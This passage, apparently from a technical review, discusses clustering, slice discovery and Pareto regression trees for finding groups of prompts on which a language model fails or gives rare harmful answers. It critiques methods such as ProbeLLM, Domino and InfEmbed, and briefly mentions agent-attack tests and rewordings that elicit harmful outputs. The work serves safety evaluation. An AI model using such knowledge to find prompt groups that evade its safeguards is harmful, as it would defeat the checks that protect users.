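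The classifier can be simple. *LLM Router* (2026) compares methods that predict from a question's text alone whether a given model will answer it correctly, including nearest-neighbour votes, logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The same methods can learn to predict cluster membership, although a cluster of 20 failures is very little training data.

A written description can also serve as the rule, with a language model judging whether each new prompt fits it. Saban's results suggest that such a rule could pick out a quite different set of prompts from the cluster it describes. GPT-5.4 labelled each cluster from its five most central questions, and a smaller model then judged whether other questions in the cluster matched the label. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, 55% of the sampled questions matched, with 93% matching for arithmetic clusters and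 30% for parts of the largest cluster.

The conversion loses any distinction that appears only in the answers. If a model sometimes misreads a type of question and sometimes makes an arithmetic slip on it, no rule based on prompts can separate the two. This doesn't matter for a forecast of how often the model fails, but it does if one kind of failure is much more severe than the other.

### Clusters from an adaptive search for failures

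*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a model's failures and groups them. ProbeLLM starts from questions in five public benchmarks and has a language model write new ones, checking the correct answers with web search and code. Some new questions cover fresh topics, and others are small variations on earlier questions. The search favours lines of questioning that have already produced failures. Each of 12 target models answered 500 generated questions, 100 per benchmark, and got between 31% and 90% wrong, depending on the model and benchmark.

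Huang and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 describe each error, embedded the question and the description together, and clustered the failures with HDBSCAN. A language model labeled each cluster after seeing its most central failures, along with failures at its edge paired with similar questions that the target model had answered correctly. For four of the models, they compared these clusters with clusters of the same model's failures on the existing benchmarks. The failures found by ProbeLLM formed 10 to 19 clusters averaging 11 to 14 failures each, while the benchmark failures formed 2 to 6 clusters averaging 25 to 114.

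They interpret the small clusters as a more detailed picture of how models fail, but part of the effect could come from the search. It may generate several variations on a question that produced a failure, and if those fail too, HDBSCAN finds a dense cluster there. In the formula above, the search raises f(x) wherever it has already found failures.

The number of clusters also rose with a model's error rate (correlation 0.86 across the 12 models). Huang and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models fail in more varied ways. However, HDBSCAN with a fixed minimum cluster size will often find more clusters simply because it has more points.

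For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found belonged to no cluster, so strata built only from its clusters would miss them. Two earlier search methods left more failures unclustered on Llama-3.1-8B, 61% and 77% compared with ProbeLLM's 37%.

To check whether the clusters depended on HDBSCAN's settings, Huang and colleagues reclustered the failures with minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 15 and minimum samples from 1 to 9. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they computed how often the pair stayed together across all the settings. The average ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models they tested, and they conclude that the clusters are robust. That is reasonable at 0.82, but at 0.55 a pair that shares a cluster under one setting is, on average, split up or left as noise under nearly half of the settings,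 so a stratum's failure rate could change considerably with the settings.

Five annotators saw sets of five failures, four from one ProbeLLM cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that the clusters contain related failures, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails on prompts of that kind. The search records how many variations on each question failed, but it generated those variations itself, so the resulting failure rates are weak evidence of rates in deployment. A developer could still start the repair from these clusters and do the counting on a fresh random sample of prompts.

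### Clusters based on which models fail

Saban clusters questions by which models get them wrong and compares this with clustering by meaning. The data cover 18 models and 2,664 questions from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four frontier models answered incorrectly. Because of this filter, GPT-5.4 failed on 80% of the questions kept, compared with about 38% of the full set.

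Each question had an ordinary text embedding and an 18-entry vector recording which models passed and failed. Saban joined the two vectors with different weights, reduced them with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN.

The comparison uses the silhouette score. For each point, a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all points. A value near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap.

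| Weight on text meaning | Silhouette | Clusters | Clusters spanning several benchmarks | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (failure patterns only) | 0.21 | 16 | 81% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 25 | 87% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14 | 79% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 12 | 67% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 8 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 (meaning only) | 0.09 | 15 | 40% | 45% |

Saban concludes that failures are better organised by which models fail on a question than by what the question says. The table gives some support for this, since clusters based on meaning overlap more and mostly stay within one benchmark, while clusters based on failures span benchmarks. But the silhouette scores are weak evidence. Saban says the weight of 0.1 was chosen by silhouette, yet weights of 0 and 0.3 both score higher. More than half of the entries in the failure vectors were missing. Filling them with each model's average gave the silhouette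 of 0.12 in the table, while filling them with zeros gave 0.77, a difference several times larger than any between clustering by meaning and clustering by failures.

Saban also ran a permutation test to check whether the result could arise in data with no real structure. Each of 1,000 trials shuffled every model's results across the questions, which kept each model's pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail on the same questions. In this run, the silhouette was 0.14 for the real data and averaged −0.085 for the shuffled data, and no trial reached 0.14.

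This test is easier to pass than it looks, because Saban kept the original cluster labels instead of clustering each shuffled dataset again. Clusters fitted to one dataset will nearly always fit it better than a shuffled copy, so the real clusters should be compared with the new ones HDBSCAN finds in each copy. Saban argues that reclustering 1,000 times would take too much compute without changing the conclusion, but 100 reruns on 1,253 points should take little. The shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between questions, so the test would give a significant result if some questions were hard for every model.

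The failure labels have a more basic problem. All four frontier models failed on 836 questions, and 809 of those come from two benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and MBPP (basic Python programming). If the labels were right, all four models would have failed on the same 71% of the MMLU sample and 91% of the MBPP sample, which is implausible for models of this quality. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed on 96% of the questions, while the much older Llama-3 70B, whose scores came from a public leaderboard, failed on 7%. The most likely explanation is a fault in the automatic scoring. If so, some clusters that combine MMLU and MBPP questions reflect scoring errors rather than model failures.

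Saban found a clear case of this in a separate set of attacks on AI agents. For one type of attack, an automatic judge reported success in 73% to 100% of attempts, but the test environment recorded no network commands. The agents had only described the harmful script. Wrong labels can cluster as well as real failures do, so a developer should read a sample of a cluster's failures before giving it its own stratum.

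Even with correct labels, failure vectors are hard to use for strata. The other 17 models' results could be used to assign a new prompt to a stratum before the target model answers it, but only by running those models on the deployment prompts and grading their answers without an answer key. The vectors are more practical for discovering groups, which a rule based on the prompt then has to reproduce.

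### Does similar meaning imply similar failure?

Research on routing, which sends each question to the language model most likely to answer it well, gives some indirect evidence. In *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025), the further apart two questions were in embedding space, the less the models' performance rankings on them agreed. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.82 on a set of science questions and −0.88 on maths problems. So similar questions tend to be hard for the same models, at least within one benchmark.

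In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) found that 95.5% and 97.3% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark in two large collections of benchmark questions. Within a topic, neighbours were also closer in difficulty than random pairs, though only slightly in one collection. When they removed a question's own benchmark from the training data, most of its neighbours came from a single other benchmark, which was rarely the one that best predicted how the models would do. Choosing a model based on these neighbours worked no better than always using the single best model.

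Predicting success on a single question is harder still. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares nearest-neighbour estimates with 11 trained routers and finds them about equally good at ranking the models that answer correctly above those that don't. It suggests that all these methods have the same difficulty using a fixed text embedding to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly.

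Stringham and colleagues tested whether clustering can recover known error-prone groups. One method based on clustering embeddings scored between 2.4 and 3.3 on a five-point scale, where 3 is a moderate match. Giving a language model all the errors at once and asking what they had in common usually did better. Another clustering method scored 4.5 on MMLU maths subjects but 1.7 on health subjects. All five maths subjects were error-prone, so any cluster that matched a subject was correct. Only two health subjects were error-prone, so the method had to identify them.

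The evidence above concerns ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to count. But the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested are more direct evidence about rare harmful answers, and they suggest that clusters based on meaning would make poor strata, because they would group the safe and dangerous wordings of a request together.

### When the dangerous prompts are spread across topics

Suppose 1% of prompts have a style that makes the model fail 10% of the time, and all other prompts fail 0.1% of the time. The risky style then accounts for about half of all failures. If it is equally common in every topic, each topic cluster has the same failure rate of about 0.2%. Splitting the topics more finely doesn't help, since each smaller cluster still contains the same mixture. A forecaster who looked only at these clusters would wrongly conclude that the prompts have no dangerous subgroup.

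A rule that recognises the style can help even if it is quite inaccurate. If it catches 80% of the risky prompts and wrongly includes 2% of the others, the stratum contains 2.8% of all prompts and has a failure rate of about 2.9%. The remaining prompts fail about 0.12% of the time, so the failure rates of the two strata differ by a factor of about 25.

The features for such a rule have to describe more than the topic. For example, Saban's study of long conversations grouped 363 test conversations by which of five models failed on them, without using their text. In the largest cluster, of 162 conversations, every model failed. These conversations covered many skills, but most were at the greatest depth tested, with the most earlier turns. The high silhouette score of 0.92 is unsurprising, because five pass/fail results allow only 32 patterns, so many conversations must share one exactly. Conversation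 length, which is known before the model answers, seems to matter more than the subject. A developer could use length as a stratum and count failures among all conversations of that length, including the easy ones that Saban's selection left out.

The model's internal state as it reads the prompt can also supply features. Torti and colleagues replaced the text embedding with the state of a 7-billion-parameter model at the last word of the question. On benchmarks absent from the training data, their nearest-neighbour router improved from 0.66 to 0.70 on one collection and from 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, on a scale that combines accuracy and cost. Part of the gain came from neighbours sharing the question's answer format more often. Torti and colleagues chose the model layer after exploring the first collection, so the smaller gain on the second is the fairer estimate. Nobody has yet shown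 that such states also identify prompts with a high risk of rare harmful answers.

Developers can also let the failures influence how the clusters form, as error-aware methods such as Domino do. This can group scattered inputs that share a weaker feature, which clustering by meaning alone would ignore. However, the clusters then depend on which failures happened to occur in the evaluation.

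## How do slice discovery methods find groups with more errors?

A slice is a group of inputs on which a model has a higher error rate than it does overall, and a slice discovery method searches labelled test data for slices that nobody specified in advance. The inputs in a slice should also have something recognisable in common, which researchers call coherence. Without this requirement, a method could simply return the set of all errors, which has an error rate of 100% but doesn't help identify which new inputs are risky.

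Slice discovery methods include a separate term for errors in the objective they optimize. A simpler approach is to add each example's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model was, to its embedding as one more coordinate and then cluster as usual. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Domino* that this often misses the slices, probably because the other coordinates outweigh the loss.

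### Searching for the region with the highest loss

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for one bad region at a time. Each example has a position x_i, taken from the last hidden layer of the network, and a loss ℓ_i. A spotlight has a centre μ and a precision τ, and it gives each example the weight

k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

Each example's weight k_i is 1 at the centre of the spotlight and falls to 0 at the edge. The search moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, while keeping the total weight Σ k_i above a minimum size S. Without that minimum, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst example. To find another slice, the method reduces the losses of examples it has already covered and searches again.

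In one test, d'Eon and colleagues ran the method on 20,000 Amazon reviews and a sentiment classifier trained only on English. The first spotlight found Spanish reviews, which the classifier consistently called negative. Listing the highest-loss reviews would not have revealed this, because almost all of them were mislabelled, such as a review that called a CD "a waste of money" but had a rating of four or five stars.

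The minimum size makes the method a poor fit for rare groups. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data, saw no common theme in the smallest spotlights, and settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. Suppose a group of one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the prompts around it fail 1% of the time. A 2% spotlight that covers the whole group has an average failure rate of about 6%, so the search would choose any region of the same size with a 10% failure rate over it.

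### Domino's mixture model

Domino divides all the data into slices, including those where the model does well. It assumes that each example belongs to one hidden slice j, which determines the distribution of three things:

- the embedding z, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ_j and covariance V_j
- the correct label y, which has probability p_j(y)
- the model's prediction ŷ, which has probability q̂_j(ŷ)

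Within a slice, the three are independent. If π_j is the share of examples in slice j, the log-likelihood of the data is

ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j π_j × N(z_i; μ_j, V_j) × p_j(y_i)^γ × q̂_j(ŷ_i)^γ

where N is the normal density, the outer sum runs over examples and the inner sum over slices. The weight γ (gamma) sets the trade-off between coherence and error. With γ = 0 the model simply clusters embeddings. With a very large γ it sorts examples by label and prediction and nearly ignores their content. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, and they advise users to lower it when slices look incoherent and raise it when the model does not underperform on them.

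A γ of 10 is less extreme than it looks, because Domino's embeddings can have 128 coordinates even after compression, and small differences in fit multiply across them. If each coordinate of a comment's embedding fits slice A 1.2 times better than slice B, the embedding favours A by a factor of 1.2^128, or about 14 billion. Suppose every comment in both slices is toxic, and a classifier recognises 95% of those in A but only 50% in B. A comment that the classifier misses is then 10 times likelier under B than under A. With γ = 1, the error would hardly affect the grouping, but γ = 10 raises its factor to 10^10, or 10 billion, which is close to the embedding's.

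Domino fits the model by expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning examples to slices and updating the slices:

1. Start with 25 provisional slices, each dominated by one combination of label and prediction, such as toxic comments classified as harmless.
2. Under the current parameters, compute the probability r_ij that example i belongs to slice j. This is slice j's term in the inner sum divided by the whole inner sum.
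3. Update each slice's mean, covariance and probabilities as averages over all examples, weighted by r_ij.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.
5. Return the slices with the largest gap between the label and prediction probabilities, added up over the classes.

The procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so the result depends on the starting point. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means clusters of the embeddings, the final slices mixed correct and incorrect predictions. The ranking in step 5 can also miss slices with many errors. If a slice is half toxic and half harmless and the classifier gets every comment wrong, the labels and predictions have the same distribution, so the gap is zero.

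Domino describes a slice in words using an embedding model that places images and text in the same space. It averages the embeddings of the slice's members, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks from a long list the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For example, if a slice contains photos of birds at sea, subtracting the average bird embedding leaves the part that represents the sea.

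Using Domino's slices as strata requires a further change because the membership probabilities r_ij depend on the label and the prediction. A forecaster can drop those terms and assign a new prompt using only π_j and the normal density, but a high γ can make this rule unreliable. In the toxic comment example, a missed comment whose embedding favours A by a factor of a million still goes to B during fitting, but the rule for new prompts would put it in A. If many failures are like this, B has a high error rate during fitting and a much lower one on new prompts.

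### Results on planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity to test Domino. Each setting contained a model and a known slice on which the model did at least 10 percentage points worse. Some slices were rare types of input, some broke a correlation that the model relied on, and some had unreliable training labels. Domino found 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. But on photograph slices that broke a correlation, it did worse than a baseline that only grouped examples by label and prediction.

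Those were the results in 2022, and newer methods report better ones. Most use precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten most confident members that belong to the planted slice. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, compared their method, InfEmbed, with Domino on the same settings:

| Data | Cause of the errors | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
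| Photographs | Rare inputs | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Photographs | Broken correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Photographs | Noisy labels | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Rare inputs | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Medical images | Broken correlation | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Medical images | Noisy labels | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | Rare inputs | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Brain recordings | Broken correlation | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Brain recordings | Noisy labels | 0.90 | 0.81 |

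On SpotCheck, a synthetic benchmark, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best earlier method, but it had a higher false discovery rate (0.15 versus 0.07). A forecaster using InfEmbed would therefore get more false strata along with the extra discoveries.

### Wrong for the same reason

InfEmbed replaces the idea that members of a slice should look alike with the requirement that the model be "wrong for the same reason" on all of them. Wang and colleagues look for the reason in the training data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example z would change if the model were trained again without a particular training example z′:

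I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two errors occur for the same reason if every training example influences them in the same way. Each error's list of influences is as long as the training set, so Wang and colleagues compress it into an influence embedding, typically of 100 numbers, and cluster these embeddings with k-means.

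This can join inputs that clustering by subject would separate. One slice from an image classifier contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most hurt the classifier's performance on that slice all showed clock hands, which look like thin snakes.

The method needs no γ because errors are already part of the features. If the calculation uses only the model's last layer, the similarity between two examples is

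(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

where y is the correct label written as a vector of zeros and a one, p is the model's predicted probabilities and x is its internal representation of the input. Two examples are similar when the model represents them similarly and errs in the same direction. When the model is confidently right, y − p is close to zero, so correct predictions end up near the origin, away from the confident errors.

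That separation makes the slices look better than they would be as strata. On 7,600 news articles, a text classifier made 475 errors. InfEmbed found nine slices with accuracy of 10% or less, containing 452 articles and about 92% of the errors. One consisted of 45 business articles that the classifier labelled as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. But correctly classified business articles that mention countries would mostly be in other slices, so the 0% accuracy is little help in predicting whether the classifier will get the next such article right. Nobody could assign that article to the slice without knowing its correct label, either. A classifier trained on the text alone could turn the slice into a stratum, as with ordinary failure clusters.

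Another limitation Wang and colleagues note is that the test set must already contain the kind of error a developer wants to find. For a language model, the method also needs access to the weights and training data. Their text example was a four-category classifier, a much easier case than a model that writes free text.

### Methods from 2026

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with image classifiers that first predict named attributes, such as "lake background", then use them to choose an answer. It finds the attributes that most affect the wrong answers, then clusters only the misclassified images by the model's confidence in each of these attributes. As in Domino, a weight balances similarity against shared errors.

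The table gives two measures for one version of these classifiers. "Top ten" is precision at 10, and "whole slice" is the share of all slice members that belong to the planted group.

| Images | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Faces | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
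| Cats and dogs | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Spotlight scored 0.13 or less on the top ten in all four. The gap between Domino's two columns matters for strata because a forecast uses the failure rate over all members. For cats and dogs, 86% of the ten most confident members were correct, but only 40% of the whole slice was. CB-SLICE gets part of its advantage by discarding correctly classified images, which Domino keeps, so CB-SLICE's slices have no failure rate either. Konforti and colleagues also chose Domino's number of slices with a silhouette score, limited to between 2 and 20, which may have put Domino at a disadvantage.

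*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) applies slice discovery to a language model by grouping 500 software issues according to how an AI coding agent behaved while trying to fix them. A genetic algorithm searched for slices in which the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, with small distances inside each slice and large distances between slices. The algorithm kept every grouping that no other grouping beat on all three goals, rather than fixing one weight like γ. The method then chose a compromise where a small gain on one goal would have meant a large loss on another.

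Muse and colleagues report that outcomes were more consistent within their slices than within the clusters from two other methods, which is unsurprising because their search optimises consistency directly. Their features come from the agent's log, such as the share of steps it spent testing, and one feature compares the agent's edits with the correct solution. The slices help developers choose which tests to rerun after an update, but they can't serve as strata because the features aren't available before the agent runs.

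### Finding a slice's members with few labels

The rule that turns a cluster of failures into a stratum has to be learned from labelled examples. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce the number of labels needed by having an algorithm choose which examples a person checks. The person says whether each example belongs to the slice, and the algorithm updates its classifier and chooses the next one.

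They tested this on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The slices were existing categories, some based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, and others on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad". Each comment's features came from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B. One version used that state directly, and another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

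Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of strategy for choosing comments. Uncertainty strategies pick the comments that the classifier finds hardest to place, diversity strategies spread the choices over different kinds of comment, and the baseline picks at random. Uncertainty strategies reached higher accuracy with fewer labels on both sets of features. A few hundred labels were enough for the identity slices, while accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" barely improved with fewer than 1,000. The best results for "disagree" were:

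| Features | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used | Share of available labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 | 2% |
| Internal state | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 | 28% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels, but that is true of only two of the four rows. The accuracy is also hard to interpret because they don't give the share of comments in the slice. If 85% of comments were outside it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate. For a dangerous group that makes up one prompt in 1,000, that classifier would be 99.9% accurate, so a test on rare groups should report how many of the group's members the rule finds and how many of its picks are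 wrong.

The experiment also started from known categories and did not measure whether any model made more errors on them, so it is evidence about learning to recognise a slice that someone has already noticed. A forecaster using this approach would need a separate random sample to estimate the slice's share of traffic, because the comments chosen for labelling are deliberately unrepresentative.

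### Replacing errors with exceedances

These methods have mostly been tested on models that fail often. The coding agents in CASPER's baseline runs failed on 29% to 62% of issues, and the simulated models in Domino's benchmark were right 40% of the time inside the planted slices. Rare failures cause problems for an objective like Domino's. Suppose a slice has a failure rate of 10% and the rest of the data has 0.1%. With γ = 10, being a failure multiplies an example's odds of joining the slice by 100^10, whatever its embedding, and being a success multiplies its odds of joining the rest by nearly 3. The slice therefore gains failures and loses successes until it contains almost nothing but failures.

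One remedy is to replace the error term with a description of the tail. What follows is a proposal, which none of the methods above implements. It starts from the elicitation score ψ_i of each prompt and a high threshold u. Let e_i be 1 if the score exceeds u and 0 otherwise, and let h_j be the exceedance rate in slice j. Domino's label and prediction terms then become

[h_j^(e_i) × (1 − h_j)^(1 − e_i)]^γ

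In step 3 of the fitting, h_j is the weighted share of exceedances, Σ_i r_ij e_i / Σ_i r_ij, and the other steps stay the same. The equivalent change for Spotlight is to replace the loss with e_i.

Exceedances can be far more common than visible failures. In the earlier example of 50 risky prompts among 1,000, one answer per prompt would usually show no failures, but a threshold of ψ = −2 perfectly separates the risky prompts from the rest if the tester can estimate the scores well. The tester can also get more exceedances by lowering the threshold.

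The indicator ignores how far a score lies above the threshold. To use that information, the objective can include the GPD density of the excess y = ψ_i − u:

g_j(y) = (1/σ_j) × (1 + ξ_j y/σ_j)^(−1/ξ_j − 1)

A prompt that scores below the threshold contributes (1 − h_j)^γ regardless of its exact score, even if that score is estimated as zero. A prompt that scores above the threshold contributes [h_j × g_j(y)]^γ. In step 3, updating σ_j and ξ_j requires a numerical search unless the shape ξ_j is fixed at zero, in which case σ_j is the weighted average excess.

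There may be too little data to learn a separate shape for each slice. For a slice with a scale of 0.5 and a shape of 0.5, the correct shape improves the log-likelihood over the best exponential tail by only about 0.19 per exceedance on average. Sixteen exceedances make the correct shape about 20 times as likely as the exponential one, while a single prompt's embedding can make one slice billions of times as likely as another. Raising γ gives the tail more influence, but it has the same effect as counting every exceedance γ times, so with γ = 10, 20 exceedances are treated as 200. A cautious version would share one shape across all slices, learn only the rates and scales, and then refit each stratum's tail with γ = 1 on held-out data.

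Scoring errors are also more dangerous here than in ordinary slice discovery. If an automatic judge consistently mistakes a certain kind of refusal for a harmful answer, those prompts get elicitation probabilities near 1 and end up at the top of the tail. The mislabelled Amazon reviews had the highest losses for a similar reason. Developers who read a sample of the failures, as they would with clusters, should therefore start with the highest scores.

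### Why the worst average can have the lighter tail

Suppose every prompt in slice A fails 1% of the time. In slice B, one prompt in 1,000 fails 99% of the time and the others fail once in a million answers. A method that looks for errors would choose A, because its average failure rate is about ten times B's. If each slice receives a million randomly drawn prompts, A produces about 10,000 harmful answers and B about 1,000, so A is the right choice for predicting the total. But B contains prompts that fail almost every time, and anyone who finds one can reuse it.

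The same reversal can occur above a threshold. This table gives the chance that a prompt scores more than y above the threshold in two slices, both with a scale of 0.5. Slice A has an exceedance rate of 10% and a shape of zero, while slice B has a rate of 1% and a shape of 0.5.

| Slice | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
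| B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 4,900 |

B overtakes A at about y = 2.4. The average excess over all prompts is 0.05 in A and 0.01 in B, so a Spotlight search for the highest average excess would pick A. A search with the exceedance indicator would also pick A, because it compares the slices only at y = 0. Raising the threshold by 3 would reverse the ranking, but then one in every 1,600 of B's prompts would exceed it.

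Domino avoids part of this problem because it divides all the data, so it keeps both slices and each can have its own tail. The final ranking would still need to change. The method could rank slices by w_j × S_j(s) instead of returning those with the most errors. Here w_j is the slice's share of deployment traffic, and S_j(s) is its chance of exceeding s, the score being forecast. With equal shares, A would rank first for scores just above the threshold and B for extreme scores.

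## How does a tree split prompts by their tails?

A regression tree groups inputs by their answers to yes/no questions, such as whether a prompt is longer than 200 words. Each final group, called a leaf, corresponds to one series of answers. The leaves cover every possible input, and a new prompt can be assigned to its leaf before the model replies, so the leaves can be used directly as strata. Slices that depend on the model's errors need a separate rule for assigning new prompts.

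Ordinary regression trees choose splits that separate high averages from low ones. *Generalized Pareto Regression Trees for extreme events analysis* (Farkas, Heranval and colleagues, 2021) studies trees that separate tails instead, by fitting a GPD in each leaf. The method first appeared in work on cyber-insurance claims. The main tests of this and related methods use data from insurance, finance and road traffic, and none involve language models.

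### Growing and pruning the tree

The algorithm measures fit with the GPD log-likelihood. For an exceedance that lies y above the threshold, this is

ℓ(y; σ, ξ) = −log σ − (1/ξ + 1) × log(1 + ξy/σ)

A higher total over all the exceedances means a better fit. The tree grows as follows:

1. Choose a threshold and keep only the observations above it.
2. Take one feature and one cut point, which divide the exceedances in two. Fit a scale and a shape to each side and add the two log-likelihoods.
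3. Repeat this for every feature and every cut point, and keep the split with the highest total.
4. Split each new group in the same way until the groups reach a minimum size or their members all have identical features.

No split can lower the total, because two sets of parameters always fit the data at least as well as one. The full tree therefore fits a lot of noise, and a pruning step cuts it back to the smaller tree that maximises

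(1/k) × Σ ℓ(y_i; σ, ξ of its leaf) − λK

where k is the number of exceedances, K is the number of leaves and λ (lambda) is a penalty for each leaf. Cross-validation can set λ. It divides the data into parts, grows the tree on all but one, measures the fit on the part left out, and repeats until each part has had its turn. The chosen λ is the one that gives the best fit on the parts left out.

The calculation is simple when every tail is exponential. The best scale for a group is then its average excess ȳ, and splitting k exceedances into groups of k₁ and k₂ raises the log-likelihood by

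G = k log ȳ − k₁ log ȳ₁ − k₂ log ȳ₂

Suppose a tag perfectly identifies the rare group from earlier, which makes up one prompt in 1,000. Among 10,000 prompts, about 100 common prompts and 3 rare ones score above s = 2.3, by an average of 0.5 and 2 respectively. Splitting on the tag gives G ≈ 4.5, or 0.043 per exceedance, so pruning keeps the split only if λ is below 0.043. A minimum leaf size above 3 exceedances would also rule out the split. With 100,000 prompts, the gain per exceedance is the same, but the total gain is about 45, which noise is much less likely to produce.

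### What the theory guarantees

Farkas and colleagues prove that, for a tree with K leaves,

E‖T̂ − T*‖² ≤ C × K × (log k)² / k

T̂ is the fitted tree, and T* has the same leaves with the parameters that unlimited data would give. The distance between them is the squared error in scale or shape, whichever is larger at each input, averaged over inputs. Doubling the number of leaves doubles the bound. Raising the number of exceedances from 100 to 2,500 divides the bound by about 9 rather than 25 because of the logarithm. The constant C is unknown, so the bound describes how the error changes but not how large it is.

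Farkas, Heranval and colleagues (2022) note in *Generalized Pareto Regression Trees for extreme event analysis*, a revision of the same paper, that the proof treats the leaves as fixed sets. In practice the algorithm chooses the leaves using the same exceedances, and the bound leaves out the error from choosing the wrong questions. That may be the most important error for someone who wants to discover strata.

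A second theorem concerns pruning. Let K₀ be the number of leaves with the best expected fit, and let D be the average fit per exceedance that a tree loses by having fewer leaves than that. If the penalty λ lies between c√(log k / k) and D − 2c√(log k / k), where c is another unknown constant, the pruned tree has an error of the same order as if K₀ had been known in advance. A small dangerous group supplies few exceedances, so a tree that misses it loses little fit on average, and D is small. The range for λ can then be empty, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee for the groups that a forecaster most wants to find.

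Both results assume that the shape is positive in every leaf. This excludes an elicitation score ψ with an exponential tail, whose shape is zero, though the transformed score T = exp(ψ) has a heavy tail in that case. Fitting the trees to ψ directly also requires a lower bound on the shape. When the shape is below −1, the GPD density becomes infinite at the tail's endpoint, so the likelihood grows without bound as the fitted endpoint approaches a leaf's highest score. A search for the best split would choose such fits even though they are meaningless.

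### How many exceedances does a tree need?

Farkas and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version, the shape changed in steps: it was 0.5 in the lowest quarter of the feature's range, 1 in the middle half and 1.5 in the highest quarter. In the other, it rose smoothly over the same range. They kept the top 10% of each sample, ran each setting 1,000 times, and compared the tree with a generalized additive model, which fits smooth curves instead of steps. The table shows the average squared error of the estimated shape.

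| Exceedances | Tree, stepped | Additive model, stepped | Tree, smooth | Additive model, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.313 | 0.227 | 0.233 |
| 250 | 0.129 | 0.196 | 0.108 | 0.144 |
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| 2,500 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.016 |

With 100 or 250 exceedances, the tree did better than the additive model, even when the true shape was smooth. With 2,500, the additive model did slightly better on the steps, which it was not designed for, and much better on the smooth curve.

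The tree's errors are large compared with the differences it was supposed to find. In the stepped version, ignoring the feature and assuming the true average shape of 1 everywhere would give an error of 0.125. The tree did much worse than this with 100 exceedances, about as well with 250, and clearly better only with 1,000 or more. The comparison is a little unfair to the tree, because a forecaster wouldn't know the true average, but it shows that 100 exceedances reveal little about differences in shape.

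An evaluation of 1,000 prompts with the threshold at the top 10% has 100 exceedances. The simulation was also easy, with one relevant feature and groups that each covered at least a quarter of the data. A developer would have many features, most of them irrelevant, and might have a group that covers one prompt in 1,000.

### Six groups of French floods

Farkas and colleagues applied the method to the 3,100 floods that the French state classed as natural catastrophes between 1999 and 2019. The ten most expensive floods accounted for 43% of the total cost, and the top hundred for 80%. About 1,100 floods cost more than the threshold of €100,000. The features included the region, the season, the number of river-basin regions affected, and the numbers of houses and business premises in the flood-risk area. Insurers know these before a flood or soon after, when they want a forecast.

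The pruned tree had six leaves:

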